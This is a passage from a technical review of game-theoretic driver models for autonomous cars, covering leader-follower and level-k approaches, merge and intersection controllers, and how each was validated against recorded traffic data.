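Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a car that relies on roles can cope with drivers who ignore them. Three cars approached a four-way crossing from equal distances and at the same speed. Car 1 came from the south and car 2 from the east, both turning left, while car 3 came from the north and was going straight. Under the rules, car 3 has priority over car 2, and car 2 has priority over car 1.

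In one scene, car 1 used leader-follower roles and the other two cars used adaptive level-k, which estimates the other drivers' levels and weighs plans accordingly. Car 1 had the follower role toward both of the other cars, so it waited. As it waited, they assigned a higher probability to it being a cautious level-1 driver, and they crossed ahead of it.

In the other scene, the methods were swapped. Car 3, now using leader-follower roles, was the leader over both other cars and crossed first. Car 2 waited for it, as it should. Car 1 took this as a sign that car 2 was a level-1 driver and cut in ahead of it, although car 2 had the right of way. Car 2 let car 1 pass, and nobody collided.

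The case study shows that a car using roles can give way when it should, use its priority when it has it, and back off when another driver takes that priority away. It also shows a weakness of level estimation. Car 2 braked because of car 3, but car 1 interpreted the braking as a sign that car 2's driver was cautious. A driver who has just stopped for one car may still be willing to push ahead of the next, and the estimate cannot distinguish that driver from a cautious one unless it takes the third car into account.

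Two chosen scenes are not enough to rank the methods. Both scenes used the same crossing, starting positions and three routes, and neither was repeated to measure a collision rate. The 100-run tests included only cars using leader-follower roles, so there is no comparable success rate for adaptive level-k. Even the wrongly taken turn in the second scene did not lead to a crash.

### When drivers disagree about who leads

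In these simulations, cars using roles applied the same rules to the same exact positions, so two of them could never both claim the lead, as real drivers might. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) treats this as a basic problem of leader-follower games, because cars that cannot communicate directly cannot agree on their roles in advance. It suggests that the players negotiate roles before the game, or that the designer choose rewards that lead to the same outcome whoever leads.

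Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested leader and follower roles with physical cars at one-tenth scale. Their follower makes a best response to the leader instead of guarding against the worst case. When one car was the leader and the other the follower, the leader crossed and the follower yielded. Two followers both stopped, and two leaders collided. Kataria and colleagues attribute the collision to errors in the cars' estimates of their positions and speeds, since one of the leaders had yielded in simulation. But the centres of the two cars came within 2.3 centimetres in that simulated run, so cars of this size would have collided there too.

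### Merging when nobody has agreed to yield

Traffic rules are even less help to a driver on a slip road that is about to end. In heavy traffic, a safe gap may appear only if a highway driver makes room, and drivers differ in how willing they are to do so. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Michigan and Ford, therefore keeps the two roles but no longer assigns them by traffic rules. In its Leader-Follower Game Controller, a leader is a driver who intends to carry on and a follower is one who intends to yield, and the automated car has to work out which role each driver has taken.

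The lane-changing car starts by giving each nearby highway driver a 50% chance of being a leader. At every step it compares each driver's motion with what a leader and a follower would have done, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then chooses among 162 possible paths, which differ in when it starts to change lanes and whether it abandons the attempt. A lane change takes three seconds, and unlike the level-k highway drivers, this car can turn back halfway.

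The controller chooses the path with the highest expected reward among those that pass a safety test. For each highway car, it adds up the probabilities of the roles under which the path would be unsafe, and the total over all the cars must be no more than 10%. If a merge is safe only when the car behind yields, the controller must assign at least a 90% probability to that driver being a follower. This standard is stricter than acting on the more probable type, as the adaptive roundabout controllers did, but looser than the 99% in the crossing and overtaking tests. As with estimated levels, the real risk could be higher if a driver fits neither type.

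As the slip road runs out, the penalty for leaving the road gives the merging driver a growing incentive to move onto the highway. The highway drivers in the model can predict this, so even a leader among them may slow down to avoid a collision.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller against three kinds of traffic. With simulated leaders and followers, it identified the roles and merged successfully in all four combinations they show, including behind three leaders and ahead of three followers. It also merged successfully in four scenes with cars that used a standard car-following formula. In one, no driver intended to yield, but all of them left gaps of 1.5 seconds. The controller mistook one driver for a follower and moved in ahead, but there was enough room to merge.

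The largest test used half an hour of recordings from US Highway 101 as rush-hour traffic built up. The controller replaced the human driver in each of 198 merges, while all other cars followed their recorded paths.

| Outcome | Merges |
|---|---|
| Merged safely | 193 (97.5%) |
| Did not merge before the lane ended | 4 |
| Collided | 1 |

The success rate, estimated from 198 cases, has an uncertainty range of about 94 to 99%. The human success rate was 100% because the test included only cases in which the human driver had merged. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to uncertainty about what the other drivers intended and to traffic too dense to leave a safe gap.

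The recorded cars could not react to the automated one, which makes the result hard to interpret. A real driver might have braked and prevented the collision, so the test may be too harsh. But some of the recorded drivers may have made room for the human who merged, leaving a gap that the controller could use without getting anyone to yield. The test shows that the controller can find gaps in real traffic, but not whether drivers would yield to it.

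*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) lets roles change during an encounter at an intersection. Its automated car plans its approach so that the other driver will come to see it as the leader and yield. When the other driver began as a leader, an automated car using the ordinary leader-follower model never arrived first in 1,000 simulated runs. The persuasive planner arrived first in 87.8% of them, without a collision. However, the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to change roles once it was convinced. The planner also depended heavily on an accurate estimate of the driver's willingness to switch. When it assumed 95% instead of the true 100%, it stopped trying to persuade the driver and never went first.

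### What comes from the law and what from watching

The leader-follower model for intersections assigns priority by traffic law and infers nothing about the other driver's character. This works well as long as all drivers know the rules, judge distances alike and choose to comply. Adaptive level-k does not use the law's priority rules. It can identify a driver who pushes in regardless of priority, but it can also misclassify lawful waiting as timidity, as car 1 did. The merge controller falls between the two, since it assumes that all drivers intend either to proceed or to yield but infers which only from their behaviour.

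More recent work relies more on inference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, train cars to infer a changing order of priority from how their paths are likely to cross, and report fewer collisions than with other learning methods in four kinds of dense traffic. A simpler approach could combine inference with right-of-way rules. The merge controller starts every driver at even odds of being leader or follower, but at a junction it could take the starting probabilities from the rules and then update them from the other car's movements. A driver with priority would start as a probable leader and lose that status only if it slowed down without a third car giving it a reason to.

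## Highway models compared with recorded traffic

The researchers who built the first highway simulator left a full comparison with recorded traffic to later work. Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues began this work in 2019 with *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data*, which compared level-k drivers with real drivers recorded on the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles.

They also used the recordings to rebuild the simulator, which now has five lanes and up to 125 cars. About half of the recorded gaps between cars were 11 to 27 metres long, so a gap now counts as "close" below 11 metres and "far" above 27. In the first simulator, "close" meant up to 21 metres. The drivers' accelerations now follow the recorded ones. For example, a driver who chooses to accelerate gently does so at a random rate between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s². The level-0 driver now speeds up when the road ahead clears,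 which the original never did.

### A wider view of the road

These drivers still watched at most five neighbouring cars. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020) raised the number to nine: the car ahead, plus the nearest cars ahead and behind in each of the two lanes on either side. This removes the blind spot that let cars in the first simulator's two outer lanes move into the middle lane at the same time. The driver still cannot see the car directly behind.

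With three categories of distance and three of relative motion for each of nine cars, and five possible lanes, there are 3¹⁸ × 5 combinations, or about 1.9 billion. A learner could never try each of them often enough to fill in a table of values. Albaba and Yildiz therefore used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the network so that its estimate moves towards

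r + 0.975 × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. The network can also estimate values for situations it has never met, by generalising from similar ones. It can even work with exact distances and speeds, so Albaba and Yildiz trained one set of drivers on the categories and another on exact observations.

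The modelled drivers choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T falls from 50 to 1 during training. If one action is worth one point more than another, a driver is 2% more likely to choose it when T is 50, and 2.7 times as likely when T is 1. These quantal responses make the drivers easier to compare with people, who do not always do the same thing in the same situation.

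Albaba and Yildiz trained drivers up to level 3, which took about 20 hours per level on one computer. They report far fewer crashes than in earlier versions and attribute the improvement to the wider view. But the new simulator also shortened lane changes from two seconds to one and drew a smaller rectangle around each car, 5 by 2 metres instead of 6 by 2, so the wider view may not explain all of the improvement.

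They call the new crash rates more realistic, citing an American average of two crashes per million miles, but their tests were too short to show that the rates are close to that average. A driver of each level drove among cars of the level below at 11 traffic densities, with 100 runs of 100 seconds at each. Even at the top speed of 55 miles an hour, that driver would cover only about 1,700 miles in total. Someone who crashed 200 times as often as the average American driver would still have an even chance of completing all the runs without a crash.

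### Counting matches

Albaba and Yildiz compared their modelled drivers with two sets of recordings from NGSIM, an American programme that collected detailed traffic data. One covers 2,168 drivers on US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m., and the other covers 1,835 drivers on Interstate 80 between 5:00 and 5:15 p.m. The data needed cleaning because some cars appeared to change speed impossibly fast. Both roads have more than five lanes, so Albaba and Yildiz assigned any car beyond the fifth lane to the fifth. Two cars travelling side by side could therefore appear to share a lane.

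They compared each person with the model one situation at a time, using a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for a limited set of options:

1. Count how often the person took each of the seven actions in a given situation. Ignore situations that the person met fewer than three times (or five, in a second analysis).
2. List the actions in a fixed order and add up their shares one by one, both for the person and for the model. Find the largest gap between the two running totals.
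3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the person were really choosing with the model's probabilities.
4. If the answer is below 5%, reject the model for that situation. Otherwise, count the situation as a match.

A match therefore means only that the test gave too little evidence of a difference. To set a minimum standard, Albaba and Yildiz ran the same test on a random driver that chooses each of the seven actions with equal probability.

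*Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models*, a master's thesis (Albaba, 2021), added the 2019 model and two standard traffic formulas to the comparison. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. MOBIL determines when a car changes lanes, with a "politeness" setting for how much the driver cares about slowing others down. The table gives the percentage of each driver's situations that counted as matches, averaged over all drivers on that road.

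| Model | US 101, 3+ visits | US 101, 5+ visits | I-80, 3+ visits | I-80, 5+ visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, exact observations | 76.7 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| Level-k, 2019 model | 60.9 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Level-k, categories | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.4 | 41.9 |
| Random driver | 34.0 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| MOBIL, no politeness | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

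The top score is an average share of situations, not the share of drivers who fit the model. It also combines the levels, so it does not show how many people drove like level-1 or level-2 drivers, or whether anyone kept to a single level.

The result is still encouraging for the model because Albaba and Yildiz did not train their drivers to copy people. The drivers learned only from rewards and from one another, yet they matched people far more often than random choice did on both roads. Albaba and Yildiz used the US 101 data to set the categories and the range of accelerations, and did not use the I-80 data to build the model. When Albaba raised the rejection threshold from 5% to 10%, which makes matching harder, the best model still matched 68% of situations on US 101 and 63% on I-80.

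It is less clear how much of this success comes from level-k reasoning. The drivers with exact observations and those with categories had the same levels, rewards and level-0 rule, yet on US 101 one set matched almost twice as many situations as the other. The 2019 model also outscored the newer drivers with categories there, although it was tested on only a filtered part of the data. What a simulated driver can see and how it learns seem to matter at least as much as how deeply it reasons.

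### What counts as a match

The random driver did better than both standard formulas, although it would be unsuitable for a traffic simulator. The formulas usually give a single action for each situation, so they can be rejected if a person does something else just once or twice. A model that spreads its probability over many actions is harder to reject. The two formulas therefore score low partly because of how the test works, and beating them is weak evidence for level-k.

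Braking, accelerating and changing lanes have no natural order, so some of the test's results depend on how the analyst lists them. The problem is worse when there are few observations. Suppose a person meets a situation three times and does the same thing each time, which does not look like random choice. If that action is first or last of the seven in the test's list, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance only 0.6% of the time, and the test rejects the random driver. If the action is fourth, the figure is about 42%, and the random driver counts as a match.

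Albaba and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that human drivers visited most situations too rarely for the test to rule out random choice reliably. Requiring at least five visits to each situation reduces this problem. On US 101, it lowers the random driver's score from 34% to about 20%, while the best level-k drivers lose only four percentage points.

Even in situations counted as matches, the model fits people's driving only approximately. In the matched situations on US 101, the best level-k driver's probability of taking each of the seven actions differed from the person's frequency by an average of 0.10. These differences add up to about 0.7, so roughly a third of the person's choices would have to change to fit the model exactly. Some of this error is unavoidable, because someone who meets a situation three times can only have frequencies of zero, one-third, two-thirds or one.

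The test shows that the model often chooses actions about as frequently as people do in similar situations. It is much less informative about dangerous situations, because it leaves out every situation that a person met only once or twice. A driver may have to swerve only once in a whole recording to avoid a car that cuts in, so the model could get every such moment wrong without lowering its score.

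Matching frequencies also cannot show what a driver was thinking, because traffic recordings capture only movement. A driver who holds back beside another car may expect it to change lanes, as a level-2 driver does, or may have learned to keep out of other people's blind spots. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025), a car-following study, similarly notes that the I-80 recordings contain no direct measure of distraction or sensitivity to risk, so it added data from a driving simulator in which participants talked on a mobile phone. Testing level-k beliefs would require a comparable experiment that records what drivers expect others to do.

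### Levels between the levels

Most level-k driving models provide only two or three trained policies. Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, argue that this is too few. In their example, a person who turns right 40% of the time fits neither the level-0 policy, which turns right 80% of the time, nor the level-1 policy, which does so 15% of the time.

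Yaldiz and Yildiz fill the gaps between whole-number levels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can draw a smooth curve through known points. For each situation, the known points are the action probabilities at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the curve supplies probabilities for a driver at level 0.6 or 1.3. The curve sometimes gives an action a negative probability, in which case they raise all the probabilities by the same amount and rescale them to add up to one.

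A search algorithm compares this model with drivers on US 101 by looking for the level between 0 and 3 that best fits what a driver did in a given situation. It starts once from each of the four whole-number levels and takes up to 50 steps each time. The model matched 80.3% of situations on average, even though it used the coarse categories of distance and motion. Ordinary level-k matched 34.8% with the same categories and 72.7% with exact observations.

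Yaldiz and Yildiz say that the improvement is not surprising, since their model has infinitely many policies. The comparison also favours their model because the search picks a level to fit actions already recorded, and does so separately for each situation, so the same person can be at level 0.3 in one and level 1.6 in the next. The 5% threshold is meant for a model fixed in advance, but the search can try up to 200 candidates and keep the best. The 80.3% therefore measures how well the model can be adjusted to fit past behaviour. To measure prediction, a researcher could estimate one level from half of a person's record and use it to predict the other half.

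Most of the fitted levels fell below 1.75, with the largest group between 1.1 and 1.5 and the next largest between 0 and 0.9. Yaldiz and Yildiz see a parallel with laboratory guessing games, in which people are mostly at levels 1 and 2 and rarely at level 3. But few people in those games are at level 0, and Yaldiz and Yildiz suggest this difference exists because their level-0 rule is a whole driving style instead of a single guess.

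A level near zero may mean only that the driver was following the car in front. Under the level-0 rule, a driver brakes when the gap ahead is closing and speeds up when it opens. Most people in heavy traffic do this for much of the journey, whatever they believe about other drivers.

Yaldiz and Yildiz also prove a theorem about the best response to an in-between driver whose probabilities are a weighted average of those at the whole levels. The payoff is one point for being exactly one level above the opponent and zero otherwise, so the best response is the level just above the one with the most weight. A different response can be better when the payoffs reflect real driving. Against the earlier Go/Yield mixture of 40% level 0 and 60% level 1, the best response under the theorem is level 2, which goes, although yielding is far better. The theorem therefore preserves the order of the levels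 but does not show that each one drives well against the mixture below it.

The journal version, *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (2023), again compares the method with ordinary level-k on one traffic dataset. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) proposes another response to the shortage of policies, which is to let a driver switch between whole levels as the traffic changes.

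### Letting the model drive

The frequency tests always return the model to a recorded situation before checking its next action. In a simulator, the driver has to deal with the results of its own earlier moves, and small errors can build up. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, a study from Delft University of Technology, propose a stricter test:

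1. Choose recordings of everyday traffic, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge, and automatically select every scene of one kind, such as a lane change.
2. Let the model drive through each scene and check whether it makes the same manoeuvre as the person did.
3. Where the manoeuvre is acceptable, check how the model carries it out, including its timing and the gaps it leaves.

Checking the manoeuvre first avoids being misled by the average position error, which can be small even when the simulated car crashes. A car that drifts into a neighbouring car may be less than a metre from the path the human driver took.

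Siebinga and colleagues demonstrated the test on a model that does not use level-k reasoning. It infers a person's reward function from recorded driving and chooses the actions with the highest reward. The recordings came from highD, a collection of drone videos of German motorways, which give more precise positions than the fixed cameras used for the NGSIM data. Siebinga and colleagues found 5,581 single lane changes to the left and tried to fit a separate version of the model to each, but the fitting failed in 2,302 cases. They ran each of the other 3,279 versions in the same scene used to fit it, and gave it the exact future paths of all the neighbouring cars.

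| What the model did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another car | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even the model's successful lane changes were riskier than the human ones. When crossing the line, the model was on average 0.85 seconds behind the car ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for people. The model was also closing in faster, and at its average closing rate it would have hit the car ahead in about two seconds, compared with about five for people.

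The problem came partly from the reward function, which penalised being near another car whether the gap was growing or shrinking. When a person moved safely into a tight gap, the fitting procedure could match this behaviour only by giving little weight to avoiding collisions. The resulting model then ran into the car ahead. The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so it could not account for the benefit of moving over early to pass a slow lorry.

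These faults belong to one model, and its 40% does not predict how level-k drivers would perform. The 40% is also not comparable with the 77% from the frequency test, which measures something easier. A car passes through many situations in the 10 or 15 seconds of a typical highD recording, and a serious mistake in any of them can end in a crash. To apply the Delft test to level-k, researchers would fix a simulated driver's level beforehand, start the driver in a recorded scene and let it drive to the end.

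They would also need a wider range of scenes, including some in which people decided to stay in their lane. Every person in the Delft test changed lanes, so a model that always changed lanes without crashing would have scored 100% on manoeuvres.

### Recordings as teachers

Some newer work uses the German highD recordings to train level-k drivers as well as to judge them. In *CHARMS*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) first trained one level-1 driver and eight kinds of level-2 driver by trial and error on a simulated three-lane highway. They then adjusted these simulated drivers to copy the people recorded in highD, with a penalty for moving too far from what they had already learned. The altruistic drivers initially differed most from the recorded people.

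In 1,800 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, a CHARMS driver was substantially safer than the other learning-based drivers, including a level-k driver that had not been adjusted using human examples. The 20 cars around it all used the Intelligent Driver Model, so the result shows how safe the driver was in simulated traffic but not how closely it resembled human drivers. If a comparison with recorded traffic did find a resemblance, it may come from the human examples instead of from level-k reasoning.

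Another reason the levels in CHARMS are harder to interpret is that they differ in drivers' aims as well as their beliefs. A level-1 driver cares only about its own safety, speed and comfort, while a level-2 driver may also give weight to the effect on cars behind it. CHARMS uses a Poisson distribution, as the cognitive hierarchy does, but to describe how selfish or altruistic the level-2 drivers are, not how deeply they reason.

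In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built several rule-based and data-driven driver models from highD and trained automated cars among them. Standard measures of how closely the models resembled people did not consistently predict how well the cars learned to drive. Even when the researchers knew exactly how the drivers in the final test would behave, training the cars among different drivers could give better results than training them among the test drivers.

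This supports using unrealistic level-k drivers as training partners if they teach an automated car to handle conflicts.

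## Intersection models compared with recorded human drivers

Tian and colleagues checked their intersection model against two recorded scenes and some average speeds, but did not compare it with any other theory of how drivers decide. Two studies from the University of Waterloo in Canada used thousands of recorded decisions and tested level-k reasoning against Nash equilibrium.

For *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) filmed a busy intersection in Waterloo from a drone. Their recordings contain 3,649 vehicles, 264 pedestrians and 43,765 decision points. The intersection had traffic lights, but they concentrated on left turns across oncoming traffic and right turns on red, which lights leave largely to the driver's judgement. These conflicts resemble those at an unsignalised intersection, although a red light still rules out many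 moves.

### A manoeuvre first, then a path

A driver waiting to turn left decides whether to go, and then how sharply and how fast. Sarkar and Czarnecki represent these decisions as a "hierarchical game" with two layers. In the upper layer, each driver picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic, making the turn, or following the car ahead into the intersection. Every manoeuvre has a normal version and an aggressive one, which involves accelerating or braking at 2 m/s² or more. In the lower layer, the driver picks a trajectory, which is a path and a series of speeds for the next five seconds.

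A new game begins every second for each turning car. The players are that car, the cars in lanes that cross its path, and the cars directly ahead of those. Sarkar and Czarnecki count 12,526 such games when they describe their data, but about 23,000 when they describe how they estimated the models. They solve each game from the bottom up:

1. For every combination of manoeuvres, generate the trajectories that each car could follow.
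2. Work out which trajectory each driver would choose, and what it would be worth.
3. Use those values as the rewards in a smaller game in which the drivers choose only manoeuvres, all at the same time.

A trajectory's value depends on its distance from other cars (25% of the weight), on whether it gives way to pedestrians (50%) and on progress (25%). Sarkar and Czarnecki set these weights by hand.

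Drivers in this model reason about one another only when they choose manoeuvres. They choose trajectories using either the optimistic maxmax rule or the cautious maxmin rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Since a car could follow infinitely many trajectories, the modeller also has to decide which ones a driver imagines for the other cars. Sarkar and Czarnecki tried three versions, in which drivers imagine a single typical trajectory for each manoeuvre, the typical one plus the extremes that the lane and the speed limits allow, or the typical one plus random variations close to it.

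### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Sarkar and Czarnecki gave their drivers quantal responses, as Albaba and Yildiz did on the highway. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)), summed over every available action b.

Here u(a) is the value the driver expects from a, and λ is the driver's precision, which plays the same role as 1/T in the highway model.

If waiting is worth 0.5 and turning is worth 0.3, a driver with precision λ = 0 chooses each 50% of the time. With λ = 1, the driver waits 55% of the time, and with λ = 10, 88% of the time. A higher estimate of λ means that people's choices were closer to the model's solution. The highest that Sarkar and Czarnecki estimated for any model was about 191. With that precision, a driver with two options would choose the better one 87% of the time even if it were worth only 0.01 more.

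Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models from three families. In ten of them, every driver is at level 0 and chooses manoeuvres by maxmax or maxmin, but sometimes makes errors. Another ten are quantal level-k models, in which some drivers are at level 0 and the rest at level 1. In the last five, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium of the manoeuvre game but sometimes make errors, and are less likely to make those that lose them more utility. Within each family, the models differ in the trajectory rule and in the trajectories that drivers imagine.

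### Level-k against Nash equilibrium

The equilibrium models generally did best. Their solutions were closest in value to what people did, and the two that included extreme trajectories had the best scores on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Sarkar and Czarnecki also fitted every model to a random three-quarters of the data and used it to predict the rest, 30 times over. Equilibrium models also predicted best, except for the one that assumed drivers imagined only one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre, which did worse than all 24 other models.

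Equilibrium therefore ranked first or last depending on which imagined trajectories were used. The choice between maxmax and maxmin for trajectories had a smaller effect. Sarkar and Czarnecki advise engineers to use a level-0 or level-1 model if their planner has time to evaluate only one trajectory per manoeuvre.

The driver's situation mattered more than the choice between models. The equilibrium model with the highest overall precision averaged 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers already turning right. For aggressive driving, a level-0 model that used maxmax in both layers did best on average. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that no single model suits every situation.

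This is evidence against one limited version of level-k reasoning. That version stopped at level 1, and the estimates divided drivers about equally between levels 0 and 1. The aggressive level-2 drivers of Tian and colleagues reason that a careful level-1 driver will give way, but no driver in this version could reason that way. Sarkar and Czarnecki also assumed that all drivers in a given game followed the same model.

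The error measure also favours the equilibrium model. If a game has several equilibria, it compares a person's choice with whichever equilibrium fits that choice best. In the Go/Yield example, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to another, so neither choice could count as an error. The test on unseen data is fairer, because in such a game the equilibrium model would give each action a probability of 50%, which is a poor prediction.

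### A level-0 driver that reacts

In the second Waterloo study, *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Czarnecki and Kate Larson try to improve the level-0 model. Maxmax had been the most promising of the simple level-0 rules, but a real driver who doesn't consider other people's reasoning can still see a gap closing and brake. They therefore replace the fixed rule with an automaton, which has two states and conditions for moving between them. In "wait", the car slows down or stays stopped, and in "proceed", it holds its speed or accelerates.

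Each driver has a safety threshold between −1 (reckless) and 1 (very careful). Every trajectory gets a safety score on the same scale, based on how close the cars would come. An accommodating driver waits if at least one way of waiting meets the threshold, and proceeds only if none does. A non-accommodating driver proceeds if at least one way of proceeding meets the threshold, and otherwise waits. Drivers may switch from one style to the other, for example when they lose patience, but the model has no rule for when this happens.

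These drivers react to traffic without working out what anyone else wants, so they are at level 0. A level-1 driver watches their moves, rules out thresholds that don't fit them, and best-responds to those that remain. If an accommodating driver waits when the safest way of waiting scores 0.6, that driver's threshold is at most 0.6. If the same driver later proceeds when the safest way of waiting scores 0.3, the threshold must be above 0.3. The model uses only thresholds of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so this driver's threshold must be 0.5.

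### Good enough instead of best

In a quantal response model, a single precision parameter can reflect very different things, such as a driver's indifference between two options, conflicting aims, or a fault in the model. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki prefer satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough, and they apply it to Nash equilibrium in two ways.

With safety satisficing, a driver accepts any action whose safety score is at least the driver's own threshold, or at least the equilibrium action's score if that is lower. If the threshold is 0.2 and the equilibrium action scores 0.6, the driver accepts any action that scores 0.2 or more. With manoeuvre satisficing, a driver accepts any trajectory with the same manoeuvre as the equilibrium trajectory, provided it is better than every trajectory of the other manoeuvre. This condition excludes, for instance, a rolling stop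 that counts as waiting but is worse than going.

An automated car cannot know which of these models another driver follows, so the study proposes a "robust" response. The car keeps a list of every combination of model and threshold that fits the other driver's moves so far, and chooses the action whose worst result across the list is best. Suppose turning now is worth 0.8 if the other driver is accommodating and −0.6 if not, while waiting is worth 0.2 in both cases. The car waits, because the worst result of waiting is 0.2 and the worst result of turning is −0.6. If the other driver then slows down as only an accommodating driver would, the car removes the other possibility from the list and turns.

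The robust planner is less cautious than the followers in Li and colleagues' leader-follower model, which prepare for everything another car could physically do. It ignores moves that no driver on its list would make. When a driver on the list might make any of several moves, it assumes the most favourable one.

### Matches in Canada and Germany

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki tested the models on 1,678 games between a turning car and an oncoming one. They took the games from the Waterloo recordings and from inD, a collection of drone recordings of German intersections. Each game covers six seconds, with a decision every two seconds. A model matches a game if at least one combination of thresholds allows the drivers' moves. The table gives the percentage of games matched, with the number of games in brackets.

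| Model | Waterloo, left turns (1,103) | Waterloo, right turns (311) | Germany, left turns (187) | Germany, right turns (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, maxmax | 33 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Level 0, accommodating | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Level 0, non-accommodating | 18 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 | 34 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Level 1, responding to the automata | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Equilibrium, safety satisficing | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
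| Equilibrium, manoeuvre satisficing | 30 | 45 | 22 | 27 |
| Robust response | 56 | 67 | 52 | 53 |

The two automata together match every game, which Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki take as a sign that automata suit level-0 driving very well. But the recorded drivers could only wait or proceed. Since one automaton favours waiting, the other favours proceeding, and the threshold is a free parameter, the pair could probably match almost any decision.

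The accommodating automaton alone matches more games than any of the models that reason about other drivers. Most drivers who turn across traffic give way, as the law requires, so a model that tends to wait will usually match their choices. A level-1 driver who expects the oncoming car to keep going would also wait, so this result doesn't show that drivers don't think about what the oncoming driver will do.

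For Waterloo, every model except the non-accommodating automaton has a lower match rate for left turns than for right turns. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki attribute part of the difficulty to impatient drivers who creep forward while they wait for a gap. Creeping is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. If an accommodating driver edges forward when the safest way of waiting scores 0.6, then stops when it scores 0.3, the first action implies a threshold above 0.6 and the second implies one of 0.3 or less. In the German recordings, left-turning cars were still behind the stop line when the games began, so their drivers had less reason to creep.

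The quantal level-k model's low scores in the table are weak evidence against level-k reasoning itself. The model scored a match only if it gave the observed moves a probability of at least 50%, whereas the other models only had to allow those moves. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki also took its precision, 0.5 or 1, from earlier work by other researchers. With values that run from −1 to 1, a precision of 0.5 makes the best action at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst. The first Waterloo study used a similar scale and estimated average precisions above 12 in every kind of situation. The level-k drivers in the table are therefore much more erratic than the people in the recordings.

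### Three dangerous situations

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki also simulated three situations based on common types of crash in American records. They ran each one with various speeds and every combination of thresholds.

- Intersection clearance: the light has just turned yellow, a left-turning car is in the middle of the junction, and two oncoming cars are close. Success means that the turning car gets out in time, nobody crashes and nobody is left stranded.
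- Merge before an intersection: a driver in the wrong lane wants to move into the turning lane ahead of another car. Success means that the other car lets it in.
- Parking pull-out: a parked car wants to join the road as another car approaches from behind. Success means that the parked car waits.

The robust planner and the level-1 drivers who respond to automata had higher average success rates than the equilibrium and quantal level-k drivers. Their success also depended relatively little on the drivers' thresholds in the merge and the pull-out. At the yellow light, thresholds strongly affected success under every model. Turning drivers with low thresholds cleared the intersection, while careful ones tended to get stuck in the middle of it.

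Crashes occurred only in the merge. The rates were 5.3% for the robust planner, 5.2% for the level-1 drivers, 2.6% for quantal level-k, 2.2% for manoeuvre satisficing and 0.7% for safety satisficing. The two models with the best success rates crashed most often, partly because their drivers had to infer each other's thresholds from a few moves, while the equilibrium drivers knew them. Waiting also counted as a failure, which favoured risky moves. The cars started so close together that, under most of the models, the merging car's best plan was to wait. The Waterloo recordings contain one real merge of this kind, which also failed.

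### What a good fit can hide

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki chose thresholds to fit moves already recorded, as Yaldiz and Yildiz did with levels. Safety satisficing matched up to 90% of games, but with average thresholds between −0.84 and −0.94, close to the most reckless value possible. A driver with a threshold this low accepts almost any action, so the fit explains very little.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki make the same criticism. They assume most people have moderate thresholds, between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore prefer the level-1 model despite its lower match rates. However, they did not measure people's thresholds, and the two automata also needed average thresholds outside that range, from 0.75 to 0.88.

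A stricter approach is to fit a model to some drivers and use it to predict others. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, did this with 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C., one of them without traffic lights. Their simulated drivers trade off speed, comfort and distance from others, and a computer searches for plans close to a Nash equilibrium. In another version, each driver chooses the best response to cars that head for their destinations and ignore everyone else. Khakpour and colleagues call this "independent" control, but it also describes a level-1 driver in level-0 traffic.

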